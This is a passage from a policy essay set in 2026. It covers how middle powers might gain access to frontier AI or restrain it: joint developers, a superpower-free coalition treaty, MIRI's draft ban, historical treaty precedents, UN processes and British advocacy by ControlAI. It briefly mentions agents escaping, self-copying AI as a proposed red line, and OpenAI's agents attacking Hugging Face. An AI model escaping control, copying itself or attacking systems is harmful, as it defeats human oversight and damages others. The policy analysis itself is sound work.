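But Davidson objects that the promise would be binding only if the US could never retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one without the restriction. Americans would have to hand military and political power to an AI permanently, and other countries would find it very hard to check that the handover was real. The handover would also make loss of human control more dangerous, because nobody could correct the system if its designers had made a mistake.

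Davidson also discusses letting allies destroy American data centres if the US broke its promise of access. The US would be very unlikely to accept this, and the arrangement could start a war. More modestly, he asks for transparency about the instructions that govern powerful AI used by the US government. Allies could ask for that now, and disclosure might reveal a dangerous design before the military came to depend on it.

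### Joint capability in selected fields

Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea build AI together for robots, factories and essential services. They would sell to hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where a buyer may care more about who controls a system than about its cost. They would not try to match American chatbots or compete on price with China, which installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about 4.5 times as many in operation as Japan.

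Japan's Noetra project could be the starting point for a joint project, with South Korea adding memory chips and Europe adding money and customers. Companies could train a shared model on data from many factories without handing over the raw data. Members would get access in proportion to what they contributed, and major spending would require a supermajority vote so that no single country could block it.

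Brookings estimates that the effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. It wants governments to help close this gap by becoming customers. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so committing 1% of that would provide €20 billion a year in orders. Companies could borrow against those orders before they had a product to sell.

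Airbus, the European aircraft maker, succeeded partly because it had binding orders and clear responsibility for delivering planes. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had little capital and no single party responsible for a product, and it never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. A joint European AI project would probably need to resemble Airbus, but European governments still compete over where to put data centres and whose companies should benefit.

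This strategy could reduce the harm from a sudden loss of access like the one in June. If a Korean power company could run its control system on a locally managed model, the US government could not shut the system down by ordering Anthropic to block foreigners. The company might also be able to reject a supplier with weak security. But OpenAI could still train the same models in the same way, so the effect on frontier risk would be small.

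### A joint frontier developer

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* makes a more ambitious proposal, that countries share the cost of training one model and then each run their own copy. It compares training a model to writing a book, which costs the same however many people read it, and running the model to printing copies. The proposal appeared on OECD.AI, a policy site run by the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), but does not represent the organisation's official view.

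According to the proposal, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China. That figure overstates the available talent because it includes people such as a Canadian working for Google in California. Europe also has public supercomputers, including Germany's Jupiter with 24,000 AI chips, but it had only 5% of the world's AI compute in October 2025. The proposal projected five much larger European centres by 2027, but Brookings now expects the first ones in roughly mid-2028.

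The proposal puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to several billion within a few years. A developer also needs data centres, staff and money for failed experiments. Anton Leicht, who supports a joint developer, estimates the total at about $500 billion over four years in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone:

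$500 billion ÷ 4 = $125 billion a year

$125 billion ÷ $700 billion ≈ 18%

The five companies' spending also pays for ordinary cloud services and for several competing AI developers. They will spend an average of about $140 billion each, so Leicht's budget would roughly match one company's spending. Leicht's budget is about 0.6% of the yearly economic output of the G7 countries other than the US, so they could afford it. So far, however, the EU and its member states have together offered only up to €10 billion for large AI data centres.

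Even with enough money, the new developer would need Nvidia chips, so the US could delay or block it. It would also start late, and *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most AI research, the company with the best model will improve fastest and its lead can only grow. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* suggests avoiding this contest by betting on different methods, such as AI that learns to act in the physical world. A successful bet could cut costs, but planning a $500 billion project around a breakthrough nobody has made would be risky.

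### Would another developer add to the risk?

Google has less reason to delay a risky training run if a well-funded competitor is close behind. Another developer would also be another place where thieves could steal a model or an agent could escape. Davidson advises middle powers against developing frontier models, mainly because he doubts that they could catch up. He also warns that more centres of power could lead to more wars and more racing, and would make it harder to control technologies that favour attackers, such as bioweapons.

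Supporters can reply that today's developers are already racing and most governments have no authority over any of them. A jointly owned developer would give Canada or Japan a vote on what it trained. Its members could require outside tests before each stage of training, and their officials would see new dangers first-hand instead of waiting for OpenAI to report them. In talks with Washington, the members could also offer to pause their own training if American companies did the same.

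The reply is strongest if the members agree on strict limits before they start. Once they had spent $500 billion, they would be under pressure to produce a model that could compete with GPT-6 Astra, and a minister who wanted to pause would have to explain the cost to voters. A developer that stayed well behind the frontier would add less to the race, but its offer to pause would also be worth less. The case for building a joint developer is therefore better if the aim is to secure access than if it is to reduce risk, where the case is weak unless the developer's charter makes stopping easy.

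### How the speed of progress changes the choice

Winter-Levy et al. at the Carnegie Endowment argue that the right strategy depends on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open-weight models. These two variables give four scenarios.

The "Chokepoint World" scenario combines fast progress with a large gap. In this scenario, huge amounts of compute produce rapid gains, developers learn to prevent distillation, and export controls keep China short of chips. The US then has the means and the motive to restrict access to its best models. For some middle powers, the best protection would be to supply something the US needs.

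The names of the other three scenarios fit the remaining combinations as shown below. The strategies in those rows are rough judgements.

| Progress | Gap | Scenario | Strategy that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Chokepoint World | Trade an essential supply for access |
| Fast | Small | Transform or Die | Adopt open-weight models quickly and strengthen defences |
| Slow | Large | Tiered Access | Negotiate for better access, and consider a joint developer |
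| Slow | Small | Adopt for Advantage | Spread cheap models through local industry |

A joint developer makes little sense when the gap between frontier models and downloadable ones is small, because a Korean company, for example, can download a Chinese model that is almost as good as the best. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that a model near the frontier is enough for most purposes, from shipping to healthcare. A joint developer is more valuable when the gap is large, but it has a realistic chance of catching up only if progress is slow.

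The evidence from 2026 doesn't clearly favour one scenario. Progress has been fast, and Kimi K3 was perhaps half a year behind the best American models at hacking. Half a year can be a large gap at that pace, though it might be a small one in a slower decade. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think the world may move between scenarios, so they advise governments to keep their options open. They consider chokepoint leverage useful in almost every case.

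The gap also affects which government matters most for frontier risk. If it is large, the worst dangers will be concentrated in a few American companies. If it is small, dangerous abilities will soon appear in models that anyone can download, and China's policy on publishing weights will matter more.

### States between the blocs as brokers

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that some countries, which she calls "technological swing states", can gain influence because they have ties to both the United States and China. Even developers don't fully understand how their models work, and neither government can easily check the other's claims about them. A country that both governments trust could provide audits, certificates or shared standards that they would accept.

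Tran's examples are South Korea, Singapore and India. South Korea delays choosing a side. After the US restricted chip exports to China in 2022, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep bringing American equipment into their Chinese factories. Singapore works with different partners on different issues and writes practical guidance, such as its 2019 framework for AI governance. India tries to change what governments discuss. As host of the G20 in 2023, it emphasised development and inclusion, and Tran finds similar language in later AI negotiations.

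The Korean waivers are the clearest evidence of influence on a leading state, but they protected Korean companies and did not settle anything between the US and China. The Trump administration also signalled in 2025 that it might revoke them. Singapore's framework and India's language may have influenced other governments, but neither is known to have changed how a frontier developer trains or tests its models. Tran describes the study as an initial exploration based on three selected cases and does not claim a complete causal theory.

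The US and China also didn't need a broker to start talking about AI in 2026. Scott Bessent and He Lifeng led the September dialogue themselves, and VOA reports that the two governments have mostly communicated about AI incidents through direct contact between senior officials. A broker could be more useful if they agreed on limits that each had to verify. For example, Singaporean inspectors might check that neither country was conducting a banned training run, if both let them into their data centres.

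## Could a coalition of smaller states make the leading ones stop or slow down?

A broker can help only after the United States and China want a deal. Two AI safety organisations, the research company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, have proposed that smaller countries try to force them into one. The coalition would restrict trade with countries outside it, punish anyone who tried to build superintelligence, and claim the right to use force as a last resort. No government is known to have adopted the plan. Judging by earlier treaties, smaller states can start an agreement that the leading states already have reasons to want, but can rarely make them give up a technology they value.

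### An agreement that starts without the superpowers

The Conjecture and ControlAI agreement would ban the development of superintelligence everywhere, including in the United States and China, but neither would have to sign at the start. Members would have three tools:

- They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of non-members' AI services.
- They would penalise a country that pursued dangerous AI research outside an agreed inspection system. The penalties would rise with the danger, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
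- In extreme cases, they would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and members could claim a right of self-defence.

The agreement would specify in advance which research triggered which penalty, and all members would impose the penalty together. If OpenAI did any of this research, the Dutch government would not have to decide alone whether to block sales of ASML's machines. The US government would know which penalty to expect, and its retaliation would fall on the whole group.

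The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, signatories would not have to restrict any trade, so the first few would not face the superpowers alone.

### Who would have to join

Together, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia would pass the economic test but fail the population test. The table uses International Monetary Fund forecasts of 2026 GDP and rounded population estimates.

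| Member | GDP, trillion dollars | Share of world GDP | Population, millions | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 22.8 | 17.8% | 452 | 5.4% |
| United Kingdom | 4.3 | 3.3% | 70 | 0.8% |
| Japan | 4.3 | 3.4% | 123 | 1.5% |
| Canada | 2.5 | 1.9% | 42 | 0.5% |
| South Korea | 2.2 | 1.8% | 52 | 0.6% |
| Australia | 2.1 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.3% |
| All six | 38.3 | 29.9% | 767 | 9.2% |
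| Needed | 25.6 | 20% | 1,660 | 20% |

The six would need almost 900 million more people:

1,660 million − 767 million = 893 million

India has over 1.4 billion people and could close the gap alone. The EU and India could bring the agreement into force by themselves, because they have about 21% of world GDP and 22% of world population. Without India, the six would need at least four more countries. Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil would bring them to about 21% of the world's population.

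These countries would be hard to recruit. Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil signed the founding agreement of China's AI organisation in July 2026, and India signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration in November. Many developing countries care more about getting access to AI infrastructure than about writing strict rules, according to Chatham House.

A large population would make the coalition look more legitimate, but it wouldn't give members much control over chips. Taiwan, which has only 0.8% of world GDP and 0.3% of world population, makes almost all of the most advanced chips. The coalition could easily meet the GDP and population tests without Taiwan and still lack control over chips, one of its most powerful tools.

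### MIRI's alternative, led by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a similar ban that starts with the US and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. Under their draft treaty, the two superpowers would form the first Executive Council and have to agree on every new measure. Countries with special leverage over AI development could join the council later.

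The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much compute training one would take, so the draft sets cautious limits. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Companies could keep using existing models but could not train a new one on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

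Anyone with computing power greater than that of 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. A developer who secretly ran 16 H100s at their full rated speed would need two years to reach the upper limit:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10^14 per second) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 years

Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in about four years, and a developer could train it without approval. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Scher and his co-authors admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make a halt last, possibly for decades.

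Inspectors could visit a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. If a country kept breaking the rules, others could impose sanctions, sabotage its projects with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, destroy its AI hardware. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first.

The draft gives smaller countries little control. Inspections need the council's consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own data centres. The two countries would also check on each other through their intelligence agencies, but Canada is much less able to do this.

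### How the two plans could fit together

Conjecture and ControlAI designed their coalition to work alongside an inspection system, and cite part of MIRI's draft as an example of one. The coalition would press states to join, and new members would follow the draft's rules on chips, training and research.

Leading states could also act first. Miotti (2026), ControlAI's chief executive, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that the US should ban superintelligence at home and then work with other countries on a treaty. In July 2026, the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen recommended a deal between all major powers to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

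Scher and colleagues outline a gradual path. The US and China could start by promising not to be the first to use AI cyberattacks against power grids and hospitals. They could then open secure communication channels and tell each other about large training runs in advance. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 would be a small step in this direction if it opened.

The treaty could lead to a serious dispute over who controls it. If Japan had endured months of lost trade to bring the superpowers into an agreement, it would not want to leave all the important decisions to a council of two. Members could demand council seats before they lifted their penalties. MIRI expects the Netherlands and Taiwan to be key players because of their position in the chip supply chain, so they would probably have the best chance of getting seats.

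### Who pays, and who gains by leaving

Some members would lose much more than others. If South Korea joined and the US did not, SK Hynix could lose Nvidia as a customer and Korean companies could lose access to Claude. Nigeria exports little AI hardware, so it would have less to lose. MIRI points out that monitoring also costs small countries more relative to the size of their economies, and suggests that rich members share the costs and give poorer ones access to supervised compute.

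In a simplified model, each country trades with others in proportion to their GDP, and a full embargo stops all trade between coalition members and non-members. A country that joins loses its trade with non-members, while one that stays out loses its trade with members. A country therefore loses less trade by joining only if the coalition has more than half of world GDP.

The six members in the table have 30% of world GDP. If Switzerland joined them during a full embargo, it would lose about 70% of its foreign trade, compared with 30% if it stayed out. The US and China together have 42% of world GDP, so a coalition without either would need almost nine-tenths of the rest to exceed half. If the US joined the original six, the coalition would have 55%.

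Real trade doesn't follow GDP this closely, and the coalition's first restrictions would cover only AI. A government might also accept large losses if it thought superintelligence would kill its citizens. But the calculation supports the proposal's prediction that a superpower's decision to join could persuade many others. It also shows why early members would face so much pressure to leave.

If the coalition stopped exporting high-bandwidth memory and prices soared, South Korea could leave and let its companies sell at those prices. Washington might also reward it with lower tariffs or better access to AI. Forethought's plan would have middle powers seek such a bargain. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the earlier paper behind the coalition proposal, calls this kind of choice the "Vassal's Wager". A country that makes it has to hope that its patron wins, keeps control of its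 AI, avoids a major war, and treats its allies well afterwards.

A member of the team behind the coalition agreement has acknowledged that its first version did not deal with pressure on individual members. He suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, which might keep South Korea in once it had joined but would also make it more reluctant to sign.

### Retaliation and shrinking leverage

The US could retaliate against coalition members as it could against a single chip supplier, and China could withhold minerals. In September 2025 the US extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. Two weeks later, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. If even the US faced such a fast response, the coalition should expect one too, possibly from both superpowers at once.

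Other countries may also question whether the embargo is legitimate. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and security, warns that export controls aimed at specific states can undermine international control systems, which are supposed to apply to every country. The coalition could reply that its red lines bind its own members too, but in practice the heaviest penalties would fall on the US and China.

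A threat of force would be even less convincing. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far it extends to attacks that haven't happened. Very few would count a training run as an armed attack. Scher and his co-authors cite the 2025 Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities as a precedent for military action, but Israel and the United States had nuclear weapons and Iran did not. A coalition that bombed a data centre in Texas would be attacking a nuclear power. Britain and France also have nuclear weapons, but the US government would probably not believe that either would risk destruction to stop a training run.

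The coalition's leverage may also shrink over time. If American companies automated much of the world's work, smaller countries would have less to offer, and *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that they would lose much of their diplomatic leverage. The US and China could also spend the next few years building their own versions of the parts they now import. And if their leaders thought superintelligence was close, they might accept a year of economic ruin to gain permanent dominance. The coalition's trade penalties would therefore be most useful before governments felt the danger was urgent, but that is also when governments would be least willing to join.

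### Do the stakes justify it?

Leicht calls the Conjecture and ControlAI proposal "admirably honest" about what it would take to change American AI development from outside, but he thinks those requirements show that the plan cannot work. Members would commit everything, with no way to back out if it failed and large rewards for any that defected. He doubts that governments with such different politics would agree to it. He also warns that prominent support for the plan would make safety advocates look hostile in Washington and indifferent to the national interest in their own countries.

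The proposal's supporters answer that doing nothing could be worse. They expect a race to end in human extinction, permanent domination by one state, or a war between major powers. They doubt that mutual deterrence, which has so far kept nuclear states from destroying each other, would work for AI, because a country that automated AI research first could extend its lead until nobody could resist it. A Canadian government that accepted this argument would expect to gain little by staying on good terms with the winner.

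How convincing this is depends partly on whether the coalition would succeed. Take the 10% chance of extinction that Scher and his co-authors use in their own argument, and suppose the coalition had a 2% chance of preventing that outcome:

0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2 percentage points

With 8.3 billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving almost 17 million lives on average, which would justify a very large economic cost. But the coalition's embargoes or threats could cancel this benefit if they made a nuclear war even slightly more likely. The early trade measures are therefore much easier to defend than the right to attack.

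Leicht's objection is also weaker if members can leave early on with little loss. A smaller agreement could begin with shared inspections and a limited chip embargo that expired after a year unless members renewed it. It would put less pressure on the US, but a government could join without risking its economy on the outcome.

### What earlier treaties show

Ireland had no nuclear weapons and little military power when its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began campaigning for limits on their spread in 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union each withheld support from an early version of his proposal. In 1961 the UN General Assembly adopted a revised version unanimously. The two countries later negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, and Ireland was the first country to sign.

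The United States and the Soviet Union joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it served their interests. It stopped countries such as West Germany from getting nuclear weapons but let five states keep theirs in return for a vague promise to negotiate disarmament. Ireland helped put the idea on the agenda but did not force the superpowers to accept it. The treaty now has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues note that most experts credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea withdrew before testing its own.

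An AI version of that bargain would let OpenAI and Moonshot continue while everyone else promised not to compete. The US and Chinese governments might like it, and it could stop dangerous models from spreading to more countries. But it would do little about the risks from the models those two companies are already building.

Smaller states went ahead with the Mine Ban Treaty without the major military powers. Canada invited governments to negotiate outside the UN's slow, consensus-based talks, and 122 countries signed in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the US made little use of antipersonnel mines for many years afterwards, and international trade in them almost stopped. The campaign probably made mines more shameful to use, but it doesn't deserve all the credit, because the US had already banned their export in 1992.

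This restraint was also fragile. The US gave antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia, which had never accepted it. Governments turned back to landmines when they felt threatened, even though the US had fairly good substitutes. Governments would find it much harder to give up an AI system that they thought could decide a war.

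The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the clearest warning that such a coalition may not work. Although 122 countries voted to adopt it in 2017 and it took effect in 2021, none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The treaty imposes no legal duties or trade penalties on states outside it, and most close American allies stayed out because they rely on American nuclear protection. Some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, but there is no good evidence that the treaty has led any government to give up a warhead.

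The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent for the coalition's trade measures. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop selling CFCs to non-members or buying certain products containing CFCs from them. South Korea joined in 1992, partly because it feared losing export markets. China and India joined after rich countries agreed to help pay for substitutes. Every UN member state eventually joined, and production of the chemicals collapsed.

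The United States, the largest producer of CFCs, supported the Montreal Protocol from the beginning. It had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and American companies expected to make money from substitutes. The Protocol could not take effect until countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so its trade measures persuaded holdouts to join a group that already included the leading states. Nobody has shown that similar measures could bring the United States and China into an AI agreement if both had stayed out.

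### What the UN has produced

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Their suggested bans included AI control of nuclear weapons and AI systems that copy themselves without permission. Within days, the White House's science adviser told the UN that the US rejected centralised global control of AI. As of early December 2026, governments showed no sign of meeting the deadline.

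Supporters hope that governments will turn to the red lines when AI becomes a more urgent political issue. Leicht replies that the most powerful officials working on AI have mostly not heard of them, and that the UN has no real power over an issue when a major state objects. A serious accident could bring the red lines to those officials' attention, but the UN would probably still lack real power if a major state objected.

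The UN General Assembly has created two permanent processes. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who will assess the evidence each year but cannot tell governments what to do. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the US voting against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to exchange views, and its first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. Neither covers military AI, and Chatham House points out that the UN generally cannot override a sovereign state's wishes on technology. The panel could still help states such as Kenya and Peru by giving them a source of advice that no developer controls.

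On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. The briefing is not known to have led to a resolution. Unlike the General Assembly, the council can impose sanctions that bind every country. But the US and China can each veto its decisions, so it could impose limits on their developers only if both governments agreed or abstained.

Votes on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, show how little a large majority can achieve. In 2023 the US supported the first General Assembly resolution on these weapons, and China abstained. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee backed a new resolution by 156 votes to 5, but this time the US voted against it, as did Russia. The resolution was not binding, and the main negotiations in Geneva require consensus, so any large military power can block a treaty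 there. Countries that want a ban could negotiate one elsewhere, as Canada did with landmines, but they would probably have to start without the states that have the most advanced weapons.

Chatham House thinks that serious international rules for AI may come only after a crisis makes the danger of doing nothing obvious. Scher and his co-authors want governments to have a draft agreement ready before then. They warn that waiting could make a ban much harder to enforce, because chips will have spread to more places and developers will need fewer of them to train a dangerous model.

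## Can advocacy from abroad reach Washington and Beijing?

In September 2026, lawmakers in London and Washington introduced bills to ban superintelligence. ControlAI, the group behind the coalition proposal, wrote the British bill and advised on the American one, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. Neither is close to becoming law. Only the American bill would directly bind OpenAI, and ControlAI contributed to it by talking to Congress rather than by getting the British government to make demands.

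### The boomerang pattern and its reverse

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Keck and Sikkink described the "boomerang pattern". When a government blocks a group of its own citizens, the group asks allies abroad for help, and the allies get their own governments or an international body to press the first government.

Argentina is a classic case of advocacy from abroad. After the 1976 coup the military made thousands of people disappear, and human rights groups sent evidence abroad. The United States cut military aid and held up export credits. In 1978 the junta agreed to admit human rights inspectors in return for the credits, and disappearances fell sharply. The junta had also crushed most of its armed opponents by then, so foreign pressure may not fully explain the decline.

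AI campaigners outside the United States and China usually work through their own governments. A British campaigner, for example, cannot vote for a US senator, so she presses the British government to lobby Washington. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes a related pattern, in which international organisations that are blocked at the international level start a campaign and work through local groups.

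Some AI advocacy still resembles the original pattern. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, spoke to MPs at Westminster the day before the British bill was introduced. He favours regulation that the Trump administration opposes, and support from a foreign parliament might help him at home.

For the reversed pattern to reduce frontier AI risk, three things must happen:

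1. The campaign persuades its own government to act.
2. That government persuades a leading state to change its policy.
3. The new policy changes what a developer does.

Keck and Sikkink found that a campaign's success depends partly on how strong its network is and how vulnerable its target is. Campaigns also do better when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable people or unequal legal rights. Argentine campaigners could name the missing and show photographs of them. An AI campaigner warning of extinction has no victims to present, and incidents such as the Medicare breach have mostly damaged computer systems. Britain also has nothing like the export credits that Washington could withhold from Argentina.

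### How the public responds to foreign criticism

Foreign pressure can fail because people rally behind their own government. Rochelle Terman argued in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that criticism from a rival state tends to provoke defiance. Criticism from a friendly state has more influence, but friendly states criticise less because they want to protect the relationship. Her survey experiments with Americans suggest that foreign criticism can make people more defensive about their country's conduct.

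Jamie Gruffydd-Jones found a similar reaction in China. In one of his experiments, Chinese citizens who read American criticism of women's rights in China tended to become more satisfied with their country's record, while those who read criticism from the African Union did not.

Foreign criticism can also work. In experiments with national samples of Americans, Tingley and Tomz (2022) found that criticism from other countries increased support for keeping American commitments under the Paris climate agreement. Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than domestic human rights abuses do, since it harms people in the countries that complain. But the United States had made a climate promise that others could hold it to, and it has made no comparable promise to limit frontier training.

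Endorsement, unlike criticism, can reassure people that a policy is sensible. Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011) asked Americans about a hypothetical military mission to East Timor. An international institution's endorsement increased support mainly among people who valued the institution and lacked confidence in the president. The comparison with AI is loose, because war puts soldiers at immediate risk and a rule on AI training does not. If the result carries over, a UN endorsement of an AI law would mostly persuade Americans who value the UN and already distrust Trump. It would be much less useful to a Republican senator whose voters dislike the UN.

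None of these experiments concerned frontier AI, and American voters may not be the main obstacle. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. About 67% think AI is advancing too quickly, and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. A foreign campaign therefore has little need to change public opinion. It needs to make politicians treat AI as urgent or help them agree on a particular rule, and survey experiments on attitudes cannot show whether a campaign would do either.

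### ControlAI among British parliamentarians

ControlAI began approaching British politicians in late 2024, with about three people working on it and no contacts in Parliament. It offered each politician a briefing on extinction risk, then asked them to sign a public statement that describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

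lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, reports 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in devolved legislatures. That means roughly 46 MPs signed, or 7% of the Commons. The campaign had held over 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. Nearly half of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting.

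Emails from the public were much less effective. British subscribers sent over 10,000, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and rates its recruitment as among the fastest. Its two writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which they declare as a conflict of interest. The signature counts are fairly easy to check, but the writers' choice of comparisons could favour ControlAI.

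The same comparisons show that parliamentarians' signatures are a poor guide to results. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won support from 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, but its bill stalled in the Commons in January 2025. In the 2000s, Friends of the Earth got 412 MPs to support a call for a climate law. The government announced a bill 18 months after that campaign began, and it became law in 2008. Friends of the Earth had more than 100 staff and around 200,000 letter-writers, and the public already knew about climate change.

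ControlAI also had far less access to ministers than its opponents. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies that invest in Britain, and a meeting doesn't prove that a company got what it wanted. In December 2025, TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* reported concerns that industry lobbying and American pressure were making ministers too cautious about regulating AI. If so, the US government had more influence on British AI policy than campaigners in London had on American policy.

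### What the British government did

The campaign's supporters have tried twice to change British law. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and eleven other MPs from three parties backed it. The government has since rejected the idea of a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

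On 8 September Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage British security by neutralising or getting around human authorities. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that might help build such a system.

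Such a law would have some direct effect on a frontier developer, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Google could move the restricted work to California, but it might lose researchers who didn't want to leave. The law would not apply to training that OpenAI and Moonshot do in their own countries.

*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support the bill three days after Sobel introduced it. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

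The request about the G20 went better. By 22 September Burnham was promising to use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he named his goal the "Manchester Compact", after the city that will host the summit. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* lists four guardrails:

- people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong;
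- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is used for good.

These principles are much weaker than ControlAI's ban. A developer could claim to satisfy all four while training a more capable model every few months.

It is hard to know how much the campaign influenced Burnham. He made his promise within two weeks of the letter, and ControlAI had already briefed the prime minister's office under his predecessor. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Dario Amodei published his call to slow down the day after the letter. Downing Street said Burnham's view came from the AI Security Institute and conversations with the heads of AI companies. The campaign may have made it easier for him to act by showing that politicians from several parties would support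 him. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government has had trouble deciding how far its own rules should go.

### From Downing Street to the White House

The Trump administration had started working against an agreement like Burnham's before he proposed it. On 1 September, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. According to Forkast, all the members, including Britain, then endorsed the "Carolina Principles", which advise against new regulators just for AI. Burnham is asking the G20 to strengthen oversight about a year after it endorsed a lighter approach.

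Burnham has good access to Trump. Their first meeting, on 22 September, lasted longer than the planned 30 minutes, and Trump called him "a natural business person" (Lawless, 2026, *Trump praises new British PM Andy Burnham but slams UK deal*). Burnham also warned about unconstrained AI in his first speech to the UN General Assembly. Trump had recently written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and there is no public sign that Burnham changed Trump's mind.

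The Manchester Compact would need American and Chinese approval. Burnham is expected to avoid any major move when he takes over the presidency in Miami in December, and to start with private talks, according to a Politico report summarised in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. That could be wise, since Trump might reject a public demand more firmly than a private one. But leaders would not sign anything until November 2027, and according to The Straits Times, Burnham himself said the world could not wait that long.

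In October Britain did regain access to new American models for its testers, but a limit on training would cost American companies much more.

ControlAI may have helped to change British diplomacy, but Britain has not yet changed American policy, so no new American policy has changed a developer's conduct.

### PauseAI's protests

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, relies more on public protest. In May 2024 its supporters demonstrated in thirteen countries, urging ministers at the upcoming Seoul AI summit to work towards a pause in training the most powerful models. In London about 20 people gathered outside the government's technology department.

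The summit produced voluntary safety promises from companies but no pause. The summit's organisers had been planning for those promises anyway, and the protests were probably too small to make a minister worry about losing votes. The protests may still have brought the group recruits and news coverage.

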